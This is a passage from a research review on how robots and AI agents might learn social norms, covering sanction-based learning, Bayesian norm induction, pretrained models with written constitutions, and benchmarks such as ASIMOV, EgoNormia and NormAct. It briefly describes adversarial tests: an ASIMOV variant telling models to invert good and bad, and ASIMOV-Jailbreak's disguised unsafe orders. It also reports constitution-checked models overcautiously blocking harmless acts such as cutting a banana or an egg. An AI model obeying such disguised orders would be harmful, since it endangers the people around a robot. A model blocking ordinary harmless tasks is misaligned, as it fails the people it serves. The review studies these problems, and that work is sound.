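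A robot still has good reasons to distinguish arbitrary rules from important ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that arbitrary rules can vary between places for no reason, whereas important ones usually vary only when something causes them to. A robot that moved to another home should therefore expect a different dress code but much the same rule about shoving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ask whether robots that ignore arbitrary rules might weaken a group, because people would have fewer chances to see how bystanders react. Arbitrary rules are also useful to experimenters because they are unlikely to appear in a language model's training data. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests models on 48 of them for this reason.

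### Learning from public punishment

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended this work to reinforcement learning, with agents that have to learn to enforce and comply with rules. Arbitrary rules helped these agents learn stable enforcement. Raphael Köster and colleagues continued this work in 2022, with agents that sorted behaviour into approved and disapproved using a classifier the researchers had written by hand.

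In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues had the agents learn the classifier themselves. In one of their two games, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by planting mostly one colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. All of them would rather eat than plant. They can zap each other with a beam that freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second zap while the mark lasts removes the target for another 25 steps and gives it a 10-point penalty.

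Every agent has access to a record of all the zaps. When one agent is close enough to zap another, the record shows z = 1 (disapproval) if it does and z = 0 (approval) if it doesn't. It also contains the scene, c, that the agent saw just before. Each agent's classifier estimates the probability Ψ(c) that the group would disapprove, and training reduces the average of

−z log Ψ(c) − (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))

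This quantity is large when the classifier gave a low probability to what happened. The agents receive an extra reward for zapping when their classifier puts the probability of disapproval at 0.5 or more, and a penalty when it is lower. They therefore learn to punish what the group punishes, and they learn from the ordinary rewards to avoid punishment.

Small accidental patterns in the early zapping grew into norms. Over 20 runs of the berry game, the most common colour came to make up more than half the berries on average. The agents earned more in total than agents without the classifier, even after losses from punishment. In ten runs of the other game, where agents have to concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution, they also cooperated better and earned more. The agents didn't zap each other less in either game, so the gains came from changes in how they used punishment.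 However, some groups in the berry game settled on blue, which no agent prefers.

A robot would find this much harder. Vinitsky and colleagues told their agents which events were sanctions, and each agent's colour showed what it had last planted or cleaned. In the lounge, the robot would have to recognise a frown as a sanction and work out what caused it. The record also counts every missed chance to zap as approval. If the robot treated silence the same way, it would wrongly infer that Ruth approved whenever she was too polite to ask a visitor to leave her chair.

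A robot would also see only some of the sanctions in the home. When Vinitsky and colleagues let each agent learn only from zaps it had observed itself, the group did better than agents without a classifier, but not as well as agents that learned from the full record.

Another result fits poorly with a theory that emphasises keeping up with change. The researchers stopped training the classifier after a fixed period (50 million steps in the berry game). When they let it keep learning in the pollution game, the group's earnings rose early on and then fell. They aren't sure why. One possibility is that once agents stop doing something, the classifier receives no more examples of it and loses what it had learned about the group's disapproval. A robot could have the same problem with norms that people rarely break.

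### Inferring rules from what people avoid

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) shows that agents can learn norms without seeing any punishment. The learner in the paper's simulation assumes that everyone follows a shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests. If an agent passes up an apple that it could easily take, the learner treats this as evidence of a norm.

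The learner updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

P(N | h, s, a) ∝ π(a | h, s, N) × P(N)

N is a possible set of norms, h is the history so far, s is the current state and a is what the others just did. P(N) is the prior, and π(a | h, s, N) is the likelihood of the actions if everyone knew and followed N. With 68 candidate norms, there are about 3 × 10²⁰ possible sets, which is far too many to check. The learner therefore updates each norm, ν, as if it were the only one:

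P(ν | h, s, a) ∝ π(a | h, s, ν) × P(ν)

As in inverse planning, the likelihood comes from a model in which agents choose better actions more often. In this model, violating a norm lowers an action's value, so the learner expects few violations.

Suppose a robot considers the norm "don't sit in the armchair by the window". The robot starts by giving the norm a probability of 0.05, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan do for every candidate. It then sees a resident walk past the empty armchair to a hard chair. If the robot's model gives this a probability of 0.9 with the norm and 0.3 without it, each such observation triples the norm's odds. After six of them, the norm's probability is about 0.97, above the 0.95 at which the simulated learner starts to comply. If someone then sits in the armchair, and the model gives this a probability of 0.1 with the norm and 0.7 without it, the odds fall to a seventh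 of what they were and the probability drops to 0.85.

In the main experiment, the learner watched three experienced agents who shared an orchard and a river and followed five norms. For example, one norm forbade taking apples from another agent's territory, and another required agents in the cleaner role to clean the river when it was more than 30% polluted. The learner acquired most of the norms within 300 steps, while methods that learn habits from rewards can need millions.

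The learner also accepted many norms that didn't exist. By the end, it had accepted 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real. Some of the false ones described things that never happened. For example, the learner concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted, because the cleaner never let it get that dirty. A robot like this might decide that nobody may use the lounge after eight, just because everyone likes to go to bed early. Other false norms overlapped with real ones, such as a duty to clean at 40% pollution instead of 30%. Because the learner treated each norm separately, it didn't recognise that one already explained the evidence for the other.

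The learner made the opposite mistake about the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to hand over apples and often failed, so the learner's belief in this norm averaged only 0.4 after 300 steps. If it had seen others scold the farmer for not paying, it would have had evidence of the duty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan agree that sanctions can provide both such evidence and a motive to comply. They add that motivation matters less for machines, because designers can often build in the wish to comply.

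Passing norms on to new agents was harder still. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps before being replaced, but the group forgot its obligations even when agents lived for 600 steps. Each obligation applied to one role, so a newcomer had few agents to learn it from. The agents also reconsidered which norms to follow every ten steps, and often gave up on an obligation halfway through. In another experiment, three agents that started without norms converged on shared ones, many of which served no purpose, such as not moving while facing east.

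Most of the evidence for this view comes from simulated agents like these, not from robots. The simulated worlds are small, and their designers either list the possible norms or specify what counts as a punishment.

### Sanctions as information

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the berry game, agree that norms depend on sanctions but reject the idea that people weigh up gains and losses. In their theory, people act by completing patterns. A person takes in the situation, recalls relevant memories, and in effect asks, "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" A network that has learned the culture's language predicts the answer, and the person does what it predicts. The theory models this network as a large language model.

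A sanction then works by changing what the network predicts. If the robot remembers that a resident told a visitor off for taking Ruth's chair, that memory becomes part of the context and makes sitting there a less likely continuation. The sanction doesn't have to harm the offender. When someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the friend learns what people expect of a prime minister, even though the prime minister never hears of it.

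In the Hadfield-Weingast model, by contrast, punishment deters people because it lowers their payoff, and the modeller has to specify the payoffs. Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory explains the same facts more simply because it doesn't need payoffs. This is debatable because the theory assumes a network that already contains most of a culture, and much of the complexity may be in that network instead. Their paper also doesn't test its predictions that groups will keep their norms and that newcomers will adopt them, which it presents as conjectures.

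The theories would lead to different robots. A robot that weighed payoffs might decide that a good enough result was worth some disapproval. A robot that completed patterns wouldn't make that calculation unless it had learned that calculating was appropriate in such situations, but it might be slow to adopt local norms. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which a person can recall and state, from implicit ones, which repetition has built into the network. They think people usually follow the implicit norm when the two conflict. A robot might therefore remember a resident's objection and still do what its training had made habitual.

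They also count something as a norm only if enforcing it is conventional among people who are mostly strangers. The rule about Ruth's chair is probably too local to qualify, although the robot could learn it in the same way.

The two theories don't provide independent support for a focus on sanctions. An earlier version of Leibo's theory, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), credits Hadfield as critical to most of its ideas.

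### Enforcement and power

A robot that learns what people enforce may learn only who has power. Suppose one resident in a care home shouts at anyone who touches the remote, and the staff let him. Other residents rarely rebuke anybody because they depend on the staff or have dementia. The robot would treat his wishes as norms and miss those of the other residents.

Hadfield and her co-authors reply that a stable pattern of punishment isn't enough. In a democratic order, the institution that classifies behaviour respects everyone's equal worth, and the community's members ultimately control it. They also argue that an authority has to be open and neutral to keep people's support, because punishment is largely voluntary. For AI systems, they propose new public bodies, such as citizens' assemblies and juries, that would set standards and answer a machine's questions as they came up. Democratic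 procedures, not AI developers, would determine who sat on them. In the care home, the robot could ask a residents' council who may choose the channel, instead of inferring this from who gets shouted at.

This is a good answer where a fair institution exists, but it gives the robot little guidance where none does. Public support is also a weak check on authority in a care home, because residents who dislike the rules can't easily refuse to cooperate or move out. A rule can be clear, stable and consistently applied and still be unjust. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that real norms sometimes discriminate unfairly, and the groups in their simulation that settled on blue berries enforced a pattern that suited none of their members.

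## The view that pretrained models already supply the norms

Engineers increasingly control robots with large pretrained models, and a fourth view is that these models may already contain most of the norms a robot needs. A robot that learned only from what people punish would know very little on its first morning in the care home. A robot with a pretrained model could start more like a new human carer, who knows before meeting any residents that people knock on bedroom doors.

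The case for this view starts with the training data, which includes norms that people have described in advice columns, novels, staff handbooks and complaints about neighbours, and videos of people following many more. A model that learns to predict the next word of a story does better if it learns these norms, since a carer in a story usually knocks before she goes in. The robot can consult the model about any scene, including one that no engineer foresaw. Pepper would have needed hundreds of visits to ask about every action in every room of a home, whereas a pretrained model can answer for all of them on the first day.

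Such a model can also handle exceptions that would be tedious to write down. Its training data include stories in which someone forces open a bedroom door because the person inside has collapsed, which provide some evidence about when to enter without waiting for an answer. If Leibo and colleagues are right that people act by completing patterns they have absorbed from their culture, the model acquires norms much as people do.

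### From lists of norms to models that see

Researchers first collected norms as text. For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), workers wrote 292,000 "rules of thumb" about 104,000 short descriptions of everyday situations, as if explaining acceptable conduct to a five-year-old. Each rule combines an action with a judgment of it. The rules' labels cover moral judgment, agreement, legality and "cultural pressure", which resembles what Malle and colleagues call normative demand.

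*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that gives moral judgments on situations people describe. Its developers trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which they compiled from existing data. They presented Delphi as a description of people's moral views, but *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replied that a model that issues judgments can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms, even if its data are representative. This objection applies even more to a robot that acts on such judgments. If the robot stops a visitor from moving a chair because its model classifies that as rude, the residents may start to treat leaving the chairs in place as a house rule.

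A short rule of thumb also leaves out most of the context. *NormBank* (2023) organises norms by situation. Each of its 150,000 or so entries gives a setting, a behaviour and a label ("taboo", "expected" or "normal"), sometimes with further conditions. The labels correspond roughly to prohibition, prescription and permission, and more detail about a situation can change the label. The paper has no data on how quickly the entries would go out of date.

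Vision-language models, which accept images as well as words, made it possible to ask about a scene without describing it first. Google DeepMind used one in AutoRT, a system for collecting robot training data. According to OODA Loop's *Google wrote a ‘Robot Constitution’* (2024), the company ran 53 robots in four office buildings for seven months and completed more than 77,000 trials, some with human operators in control. DeepMind included a "Robot Constitution" in the language model's instructions, with rules to avoid tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. A care-home robot couldn't work under these rules, because nearly everything it does involves people.

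### How a scene becomes a constraint on a plan

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, tried to produce more detailed rules automatically. They took ordinary photographs of homes and offices and used a model to suggest a change that would make each scene risky, such as adding a small child beside the robot. An image generator then made the new picture. For each picture, the model generated several contexts, good and bad instructions for each context, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. Other software merged the rules into a constitution.

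The model can also amend a rule by generating a case where the rule gives the wrong answer. For example, a robot forbidden to injure humans might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the model amends the rule to require the robot to minimise harm.

To check an instruction, the robot gives the model the constitution, the camera image, a sentence or two of context and the instruction, and asks whether the instruction violates the constitution. The model outputs "True" or "False", along with a reason, the relevant rule and a suggested fix. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model outputs "True", a rule about fire hazards and a suggestion to turn off the stove first.

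Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, so the robot can also get a measure of confidence. In its simplest form, the violation score is

v = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

Suppose the robot plans to rest a tea tray on Ruth's empty armchair, and its constitution includes a rule to respect other people's property. With invented probabilities of 0.24 for "True" and 0.56 for "False", the score v is 0.3. A robot that blocks actions with a score above 0.5 would put the tray on the chair. If the context includes the facts that the chair is Ruth's and that the others leave it empty, the probabilities might become 0.72 and 0.08. The score is then 0.9, so the robot blocks that step and plans to use the table. The robot had the same general rule in both cases but needed a local fact to apply it.

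Sermanet and colleagues suggest putting this check in a separate "safety brain" between the model that plans and the controls that move the robot. They tested the check but did not build the whole system.

The proposal combines this view with the one that favours explicit norms. People can read and edit the written constitution, and the model uses its general knowledge to interpret the rules. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review each constitution before a robot uses it, because different places need different rules. Robots in a factory might need to freeze whenever a person is near, while those in a hospital might need to keep working.

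### How much the constitutions helped

The same paper introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, which compares a model's judgments with the answers people voted for. Its questions come from the altered photographs, injury reports from about 100 American hospitals, and dilemmas, many of them based on science fiction. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 83.6% of the time with no constitution and 87.7% with the constitution that did best overall.

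That constitution is known for a different figure, 84.3%, which is the average of its scores on the ordinary test and a harder version. The harder version instructed the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution. Agreement with people fell to 33.6% without a constitution, but only to 80.9% with this one. The constitution therefore helped mainly by protecting against a corrupted model.

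Under ordinary conditions, the best of the constitutions with published scores reached 88.8% with only two rules. It had about 900 characters, while the one that did best overall had nearly 300,000. This is good evidence that the model already contained most of what the test required in that setting.

Even the small gain under ordinary conditions may depend on wording. The researchers asked whether an instruction was undesirable when there was no constitution, and whether it violated the constitution when there was one. They acknowledge that the first question is more ambiguous and puts the model at a disadvantage. A one-line constitution called "You Decide" lowered the score to 76.1%. A care home that relied on such a check would have to test the exact wording it planned to use.

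ASIMOV also barely tests manners, because most of its questions concern danger. Its first major successor, ASIMOV-2.0, concentrates on danger too. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) presents this benchmark, which covers injuries, hazards that develop during a video, and the limits of particular robot bodies, such as how much force an arm may use. The paper found a gap between models' performance on text and on other kinds of input. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, every major model in those tests, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, violated the limits at least 30% of the time when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together.

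### Choosing what to do in a video

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a wider range of norms, including politeness, privacy, personal space and cooperation. It used 1,077 first-person video clips and 1,853 multiple-choice questions. Models generated the answer options, and two people checked each question. For each clip, the model being tested had to choose the most appropriate of five next actions, choose the best justification, and mark every sensible action.

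In many clips, norms conflict. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping a safe distance. The best answer is to get to dry ground first.

People chose both the right action and the right justification 92.4% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 53.7% of the time. Without the video, the model scored 22.1%, slightly below the 25.3% it would have scored by always choosing the same option, so it was using the video. However, the researchers had already removed questions that a model could answer without the video.

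The gap between people and models was smaller when they were asked which actions were sensible. Rezaei and colleagues scored each model by how much its selection overlapped with people's. People scored 85.1% and the best model 66.0%, while making the same selection every time scored 40.5%. This question is closer to what a norm requires, because a robot that always chose an acceptable action would break no norms, even if it rarely chose the best one. The headline scores may therefore understate the models' knowledge of norms, though 66% is still too low for a robot to rely on.

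Rezaei and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning on 100 tasks. They attribute more than 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and fewer than 25% to perception. In one clip, though, Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook what was happening for a leg press exercise and chose to help with the lift. The percentages are approximate because a model's written reasoning may differ from the process that produced its answer. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better.

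### Following a norm that nobody mentions

A multiple-choice question makes it clear that there is something to judge, whereas a care-home resident just asks the robot to fetch her slippers. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow norms when given ordinary requests like this. They built 550 simulated scenes in which a model could reach its goal either by following a norm or by breaking it. In one, the model has to reach a bin across the road, and the instruction doesn't mention the zebra crossing nearby. The software scored the model's actions and ignored its explanations.

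Across all trials, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal 67.4% of the time but followed the norm only 24.7% of the time. In nearly half of the trials, they reached the goal but broke the norm in doing so.

Zhao and colleagues then added different kinds of help to the instructions. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro over all 550 scenes:

| Help added to the instruction | Example or source | Goal reached | Norm followed |
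|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 77.6% | 21.6% |
| Five general norms | Retrieved from NormBank | 83.6% | 24.5% |
| A broad reminder | "Please follow traffic rules" | 78.9% | 43.5% |
| A hint from a small model trained for the purpose | Generated from the image and the goal | 74.2% | 50.2% |
| The relevant facts about the scene | There is a marked crossing | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| The specific norm | Use the crossing | 74.9% | 70.4% |

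The broad reminder doubled compliance without specifying which norm applied, so the model must have already had some of the relevant knowledge and failed to use it. This is evidence that pretrained models contain norms, but also that a robot driven by one may not follow them. The scenes about private rooms are the closest to a care home. In these, a friend asks the model to find his ball, which is in someone else's bedroom. The three models respected the room's privacy in 0.7% of trials when the instruction didn't mention privacy, and in 71.3% when it included a rule against entering a bedroom without permission.

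Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty is noticing which parts of a scene matter. The results fit this explanation, because a description of the relevant facts helped almost as much as the norm itself. But people wrote those descriptions and chose what to include. For the private rooms, the description also included an instruction to consider whether to enter even though the bedroom door was open, which nearly states the norm. The weak result for NormBank is also hard to interpret, because nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant. Retrieval worked better for Rezaei and colleagues, who nearly doubled performance on videos from robots by retrieving material from EgoNormia.

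Some of the lowest scores may have another cause, which is that each trial ended when the model decided it had finished. Without help, no model ever put the mop away after cleaning the floor or washed its dish after eating. But a person might also report that the floor was clean before putting the mop away. The main results include no scores for people, so it isn't clear how many of these scenes a person would pass.

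A designer could add a reminder to every instruction, or have a second model check each action, as Sermanet and colleagues propose. The reminder is easy to add, but with it the three models still broke the norm in more than half of trials. Stating the specific norm works better, but then somebody has to know it in advance, which removes much of the advantage of a pretrained model. Even when given the specific norm, the three models both followed it and reached the goal in only 50.6% of trials. They sometimes gave up the goal to follow the norm, or broke the norm to reach the goal.

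Safety researchers have similar doubts about tests that only ask for judgments. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied systems, calls text-based tests a useful but limited guide to how such systems behave. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, argue that yes-or-no judgments don't adequately show whether a model will make safe decisions. They therefore include 540 tasks that unfold over time.

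### What robot developers claim

SONAR used a language model only to generate dialogue, but newer systems give models much more control. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics family includes models that plan tasks and others that turn images and instructions into movement. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) lists "respectful dialogue with humans" as one layer of safety, which in practice means policies against content such as hate speech, sexually explicit material and personal information. The policy on personal information might stop a robot from identifying a resident to a stranger, but it wasn't designed for a lounge where everyone already knows Ruth and some want to hear about her illness.

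The releases of 2026 concentrate on physical safety. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says that the planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is better at detecting people and can stop the robot safely if someone comes too close. She also introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when it is uncertain. Asking for help would also be valuable for norms, but stopping whenever someone approaches would often be unhelpful, for example when Ruth reaches out to take her tea.

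Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), the company reported a 43% increase in safe task completion when people were nearby. It also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of disguised unsafe orders. Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. Infobae notes that nobody outside the company has verified these figures.

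These claims concern injuries, harmful speech and attempts to trick the robot. A robot could handle all three well and still walk into a resident's bedroom without knocking. Google DeepMind also tells users, in its official description of the model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), not to use it for safety-critical work in settings such as healthcare. That would probably rule out using it to give Ruth her medication, though perhaps not to bring her tea.

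### Recall and understanding

Critics of this view also argue that a model may recall norms without understanding them. Sermanet and colleagues ran a live test in which a model watched a video call and judged instructions against a constitution. It correctly allowed a person to cut a banana with a knife, and it objected when a hand replaced the banana on the board. But in another trial it objected to cutting a banana because one rule protected fragile items. The rule's wording roughly fit the scene, but the model had missed its purpose.

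Defenders of this view can reply that people follow many norms they cannot explain. A carer may knock on doors for years without thinking about dignity. Recall may well be enough for a common norm in a typical setting. Understanding matters more when the setting is unusual or the norm is too local to appear in any training data. How well models handle such norms is a separate question.

### Whose norms the models contain

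A pretrained model learns most about the norms of people who write a lot online, and the collections that researchers use to study norms have a similar bias. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) lists the sources of the situations in one such collection, Social Chemistry 101, including two Reddit forums (one for confessions and one where people ask whether they were in the wrong), very short stories, and letters to an advice columnist. Care home residents are probably not typical Reddit users. A robot that called everyone by their first name might seem friendly to its developers but rude to a resident who expects to be called Mrs Hughes.

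Social Chemistry 101 also includes ratings for 400 of its rules, each rated by 50 people from a group of 100. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* used these ratings to test whose views language models match. Fifty ratings per rule can reveal disagreements that a single label would hide. A robot needs to know about these disagreements because a norm that only half the residents accept calls for more caution than one they all share.

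Physical safety has cultural aspects too. In another live trial, the model applied a rule against harming living things and did not allow someone to cut an egg. Sermanet and colleagues decline to call this an error, because some people consider it wrong to eat animal products. They conclude that people should amend constitutions to fit the values of the group concerned, and they don't recommend a single constitution for all robots.

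A model may also contain the norms of many cultures, including ones its usual answers don't reflect. Telling it that it is in a care home in Osaka, or that most residents are over eighty, might bring out more suitable norms. This could reduce the bias, but it won't work well for groups that rarely appear in the training data, and the robot might apply a stereotype. It also wouldn't help with Ruth's armchair, because the robot can't work out where she sits from her age and nationality.

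Someone would still have to tell the robot about the chair, or the robot would have to learn about it by watching. A pretrained model could draft the starting set of norms, which would save much of the work that Malle and colleagues' method requires. Residents and staff would have to check the draft carefully, because a norm from somewhere else can look as plausible as one of their own.

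## Whether watching people can reveal a norm rather than a habit or a preference

A robot that watches the lounge for a week will see that only Ruth uses the armchair by the window. The other residents may be respecting her claim to it, or they may find the window draughty. Malle and colleagues list four kinds of evidence that could help a newcomer tell which explanation is right: explicit instructions, patterns in people's behaviour, the consequences of that behaviour, and approval or disapproval. They argue that a robot would need more than observation to learn a community's norms.

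### What each kind of evidence leaves out

An instruction is the most direct evidence of a norm. Its wording can show how strongly people demand something, and a remark such as "everybody here is making a donation" also indicates how many people comply. But communities put few of their rules on signs, and people may state them aloud even less often. When people do state a rule, they leave out much of the context. "Don't sit there" could apply always or only until someone gets back from lunch.

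Patterns of behaviour are easier to observe. A newcomer to a cafeteria can watch whether other people clear away their own dishes, and children infer norms from what others do from the age of two or three. This works better for prescriptions than for prohibitions, because an observer usually can't see people obeying a prohibition. Staff who avoid discussing Ruth's illness in the lounge look the same as staff who haven't thought about it. A behaviour may also be common only because many people enjoy it.

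The consequences of a behaviour can help to separate norms from desires. A norm is more likely if people pass up something they would have liked, or if they benefit others at a loss to themselves, as when they tip. A rare act that visibly harms someone suggests that whoever did it has broken a prohibition. But to use this evidence, a robot has to infer what people gave up, because it can't observe that directly.

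Disapproval reveals a prohibition both to the offender and to anyone watching, and a shout suggests a stronger norm than a frown does. Approval is much less useful because people rarely praise compliance, such as a carer knocking before entering. Malle and colleagues point out that disapproval is also less frequent where most people comply, so a robot would see less of it in a well-behaved home.

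### Queueing and eating ice cream

To illustrate the problem, Malle and colleagues describe a warm day at the beach, when many people are eating ice cream and many are standing in line to buy it. Only the queueing follows a norm. Everyone would rather order as soon as they arrive, so the fact that they wait is evidence of a norm rather than a preference. People also vary much less in how they queue than in how they eat their ice cream, which is further evidence of a norm.

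Bayes' rule shows how much it matters that an action is inconvenient for the person doing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot starts with even odds that a norm governs queueing, then sees five people join the back of the line. Its model gives each person a 0.9 probability of doing this if there is a norm and 0.3 if there isn't. Each person therefore triples the odds, and five people multiply them by 3⁵ = 243. The probability of a norm is now 243/244, or over 0.99.

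The robot then considers whether a norm requires people to eat ice cream, again starting from even odds. It sees five people eating ice cream, but they probably would have done so anyway, so the probability that each person eats it is 0.9 with a norm and 0.85 without one. The five observations multiply the odds of a norm by only (0.9/0.85)⁵, or about 1.33, which raises its probability to about 0.57. The robot would have to watch 81 people eat ice cream before that probability reached 0.99.

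The different results come entirely from the robot's estimates of what people would do without a norm. If it thought that people enjoyed standing in line, it would learn almost nothing from the queue. The calculation also assumes that the five people act independently, although the fifth may queue only because the other four are blocking the counter.

When everyone does something that takes effort, they aren't always following a norm. If there is a wet patch on the lounge floor, every resident will walk around it, but nobody demands this of the others. Some norms are also pleasant to follow, so following them can look like a preference. Suppose the home expects everyone to take a slice of cake on a resident's birthday. The robot will see this as appetite until it sees someone who dislikes cake accept a slice.

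### The objection to inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. Malle and colleagues accept that it can pick up patterns in particular contexts and may be able to represent how strongly people demand something. But they argue that without additions it can't distinguish actions that benefit the individual from actions that benefit the community. On the beach, it would give both queueing and eating ice cream a high reward.

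They also argue that the method can't identify which norms apply to whom. In a classroom, the students sit and raise their hands while the teacher walks around and speaks at will. An algorithm that learned one set of rules from everybody in the room would infer that the teacher was violating norms.

This problem is easier to fix than the confusion of norms with desires. Designers can include each person's role in the state description, so the robot estimates separate rewards for nurses and visitors. It will then have less evidence about each role, and none about its own role if it is the only robot in the home.

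Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan base their learner on the assumption that people share norms but not desires, which offers one way to tell norms from preferences. If residents with very different tastes all avoid the same armchair, a shared norm is a better explanation than coincidence. The assumption works less well on the beach, where most people want ice cream.

### Inferring constraints separately from rewards

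A related approach is to assume that the robot already knows what people want, and to look for restrictions that would explain why they don't get more of it. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of choice model as inverse planning, but apply it to whole paths. The probability of a path, ξ, depends on its total reward, R(ξ):

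P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R) over all available paths. A constraint removes some paths, which lowers Z and makes the remaining paths more probable. The algorithm looks for the constraint that removes the most probability without removing any observed path.

Suppose a carer can get from the kitchen to the garden through Ruth's bedroom, along the corridor or around the outside of the building. If we give these routes invented rewards of −2, −4 and −7, the robot predicts that a carer will choose them with probabilities of 88%, 12% and less than 1%. But the carers always use the corridor. If the robot adds a constraint against walking through the bedroom to its model, the probability of the corridor rises to 95%. A constraint against walking around the outside would leave the corridor at about 12%. The robot therefore infers that the bedroom is off limits, even though it has never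 seen anyone enter it or get into trouble for it.

This method partly solves the problem that when people obey a prohibition, the robot has no action to observe. A shortcut that nobody takes is evidence of a prohibition if the robot knows that people would otherwise want to take it. The method also uses the benefits that people give up as evidence. Malle and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no algorithm at the time could do this.

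However, the robot has to know the rewards. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of rewards and constraints can fit the same behaviour. The carers might avoid the bedroom because of a rule, or because they dislike its smell. Most methods therefore assume that the rewards are observable and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. Scobee and Sastry suggest first learning the rewards in a setting without the constraint. In one of their tests, they learned a reward from people walking across an empty space and used it to detect a new obstacle from the way people walked. A robot could perhaps learn how carers move around an unoccupied wing, but it would be harder to find a place where nobody has norms about privacy. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023)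 addresses the case where the rewards are not known.

Scobee and Sastry's method also requires every observed path to respect the constraint. If one carer rushes through Ruth's bedroom in an emergency, the robot can't learn the general rule against it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner handles exceptions better, because a violation only makes a norm less probable.

A constraint also need not be a norm. Scobee and Sastry count both impossible and prohibited behaviour as constraints. In their example, a speed limit may keep a car below 100 km/h, while its engine may limit its acceleration. The carers may likewise avoid the bedroom because its garden door is locked. The method can show that something keeps people from taking a shortcut, but not that they demand that others avoid it.

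### An experiment with norms that models can't have read about

Disapproval should help distinguish a norm from a habit or a preference, because people object when someone walks through a private bedroom but not when someone fails to copy a colleague's habits. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues tested whether language models can use this kind of evidence. Of their 48 arbitrary norms, 38 used ordinary features of writing, such as including a tick symbol, ending with "(end)" or using fewer than 30 words. The other ten used made-up words, such as "plok" for "therefore".

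In each run, three language models discussed difficult multiple-choice questions. Two of them, both OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, knew the norm and followed it. The third was a newcomer, Google's small Gemma 3 4B. The others shared their answers and reasoning if the newcomer's latest message followed the norm, and otherwise replied "No response." The newcomer mostly watched at first, then gradually took part more. It answered more questions correctly when it followed the norm, because it could learn from the others.

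A newcomer with only a record of its last ten discussions failed to learn the norms, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. Even Claude Sonnet, a much more capable model from Anthropic, largely failed in this condition. Wynn and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a separate component for inferring norms.

Some of the improvement may instead have come from telling the model what to look for, much as a broad reminder doubled compliance in NormAct. The newcomer's instructions encouraged it to restart the discussion if the others wouldn't engage, but didn't mention a norm. The prompts for three of the four added components told the model to look for a hidden rule, and the fourth told it to match how the others communicated.

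Each component edited the newcomer's messages before the others received them:

| Component | How it works | How often the newcomer followed the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Edits the message to match how the others write | 61.4% on average, the best of the four |
| Infer + Edit | Writes a description of the norm, then edits the message to fit it | 63.3% with Gemma 4 31B, 11.9% with GPT-5 Nano, 5.9% with Qwen3 8B |
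| Contrastive | Compares the others' messages with newcomer messages that they refused to answer | Very often for some norms, never for many others |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each agent believes the norm to be and how strongly it enforces it | Especially often for norms about symbols; 20.0% in a separate test on six norms |

The choice of model inside the component also made a large difference. Gemma 4 31B averaged 68.5%, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B averaged 35.8%, and GPT-5 Nano averaged 34.5%. Norms that required only a small insertion, such as a symbol or a fixed phrase, were easiest, at 60.8%. Norms that depended on the whole message averaged 31.7%, and those that required an exact count, such as using "true" exactly twice, averaged 17.2%.

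Some of these failures probably come from trouble carrying out the norm rather than learning it, since a model may know the rule and still miscount words. But that can't explain every result. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B followed a norm to start with the made-up word "gramblix" 62% of the time, but only 1.6% of the time when the word was "zorbax".

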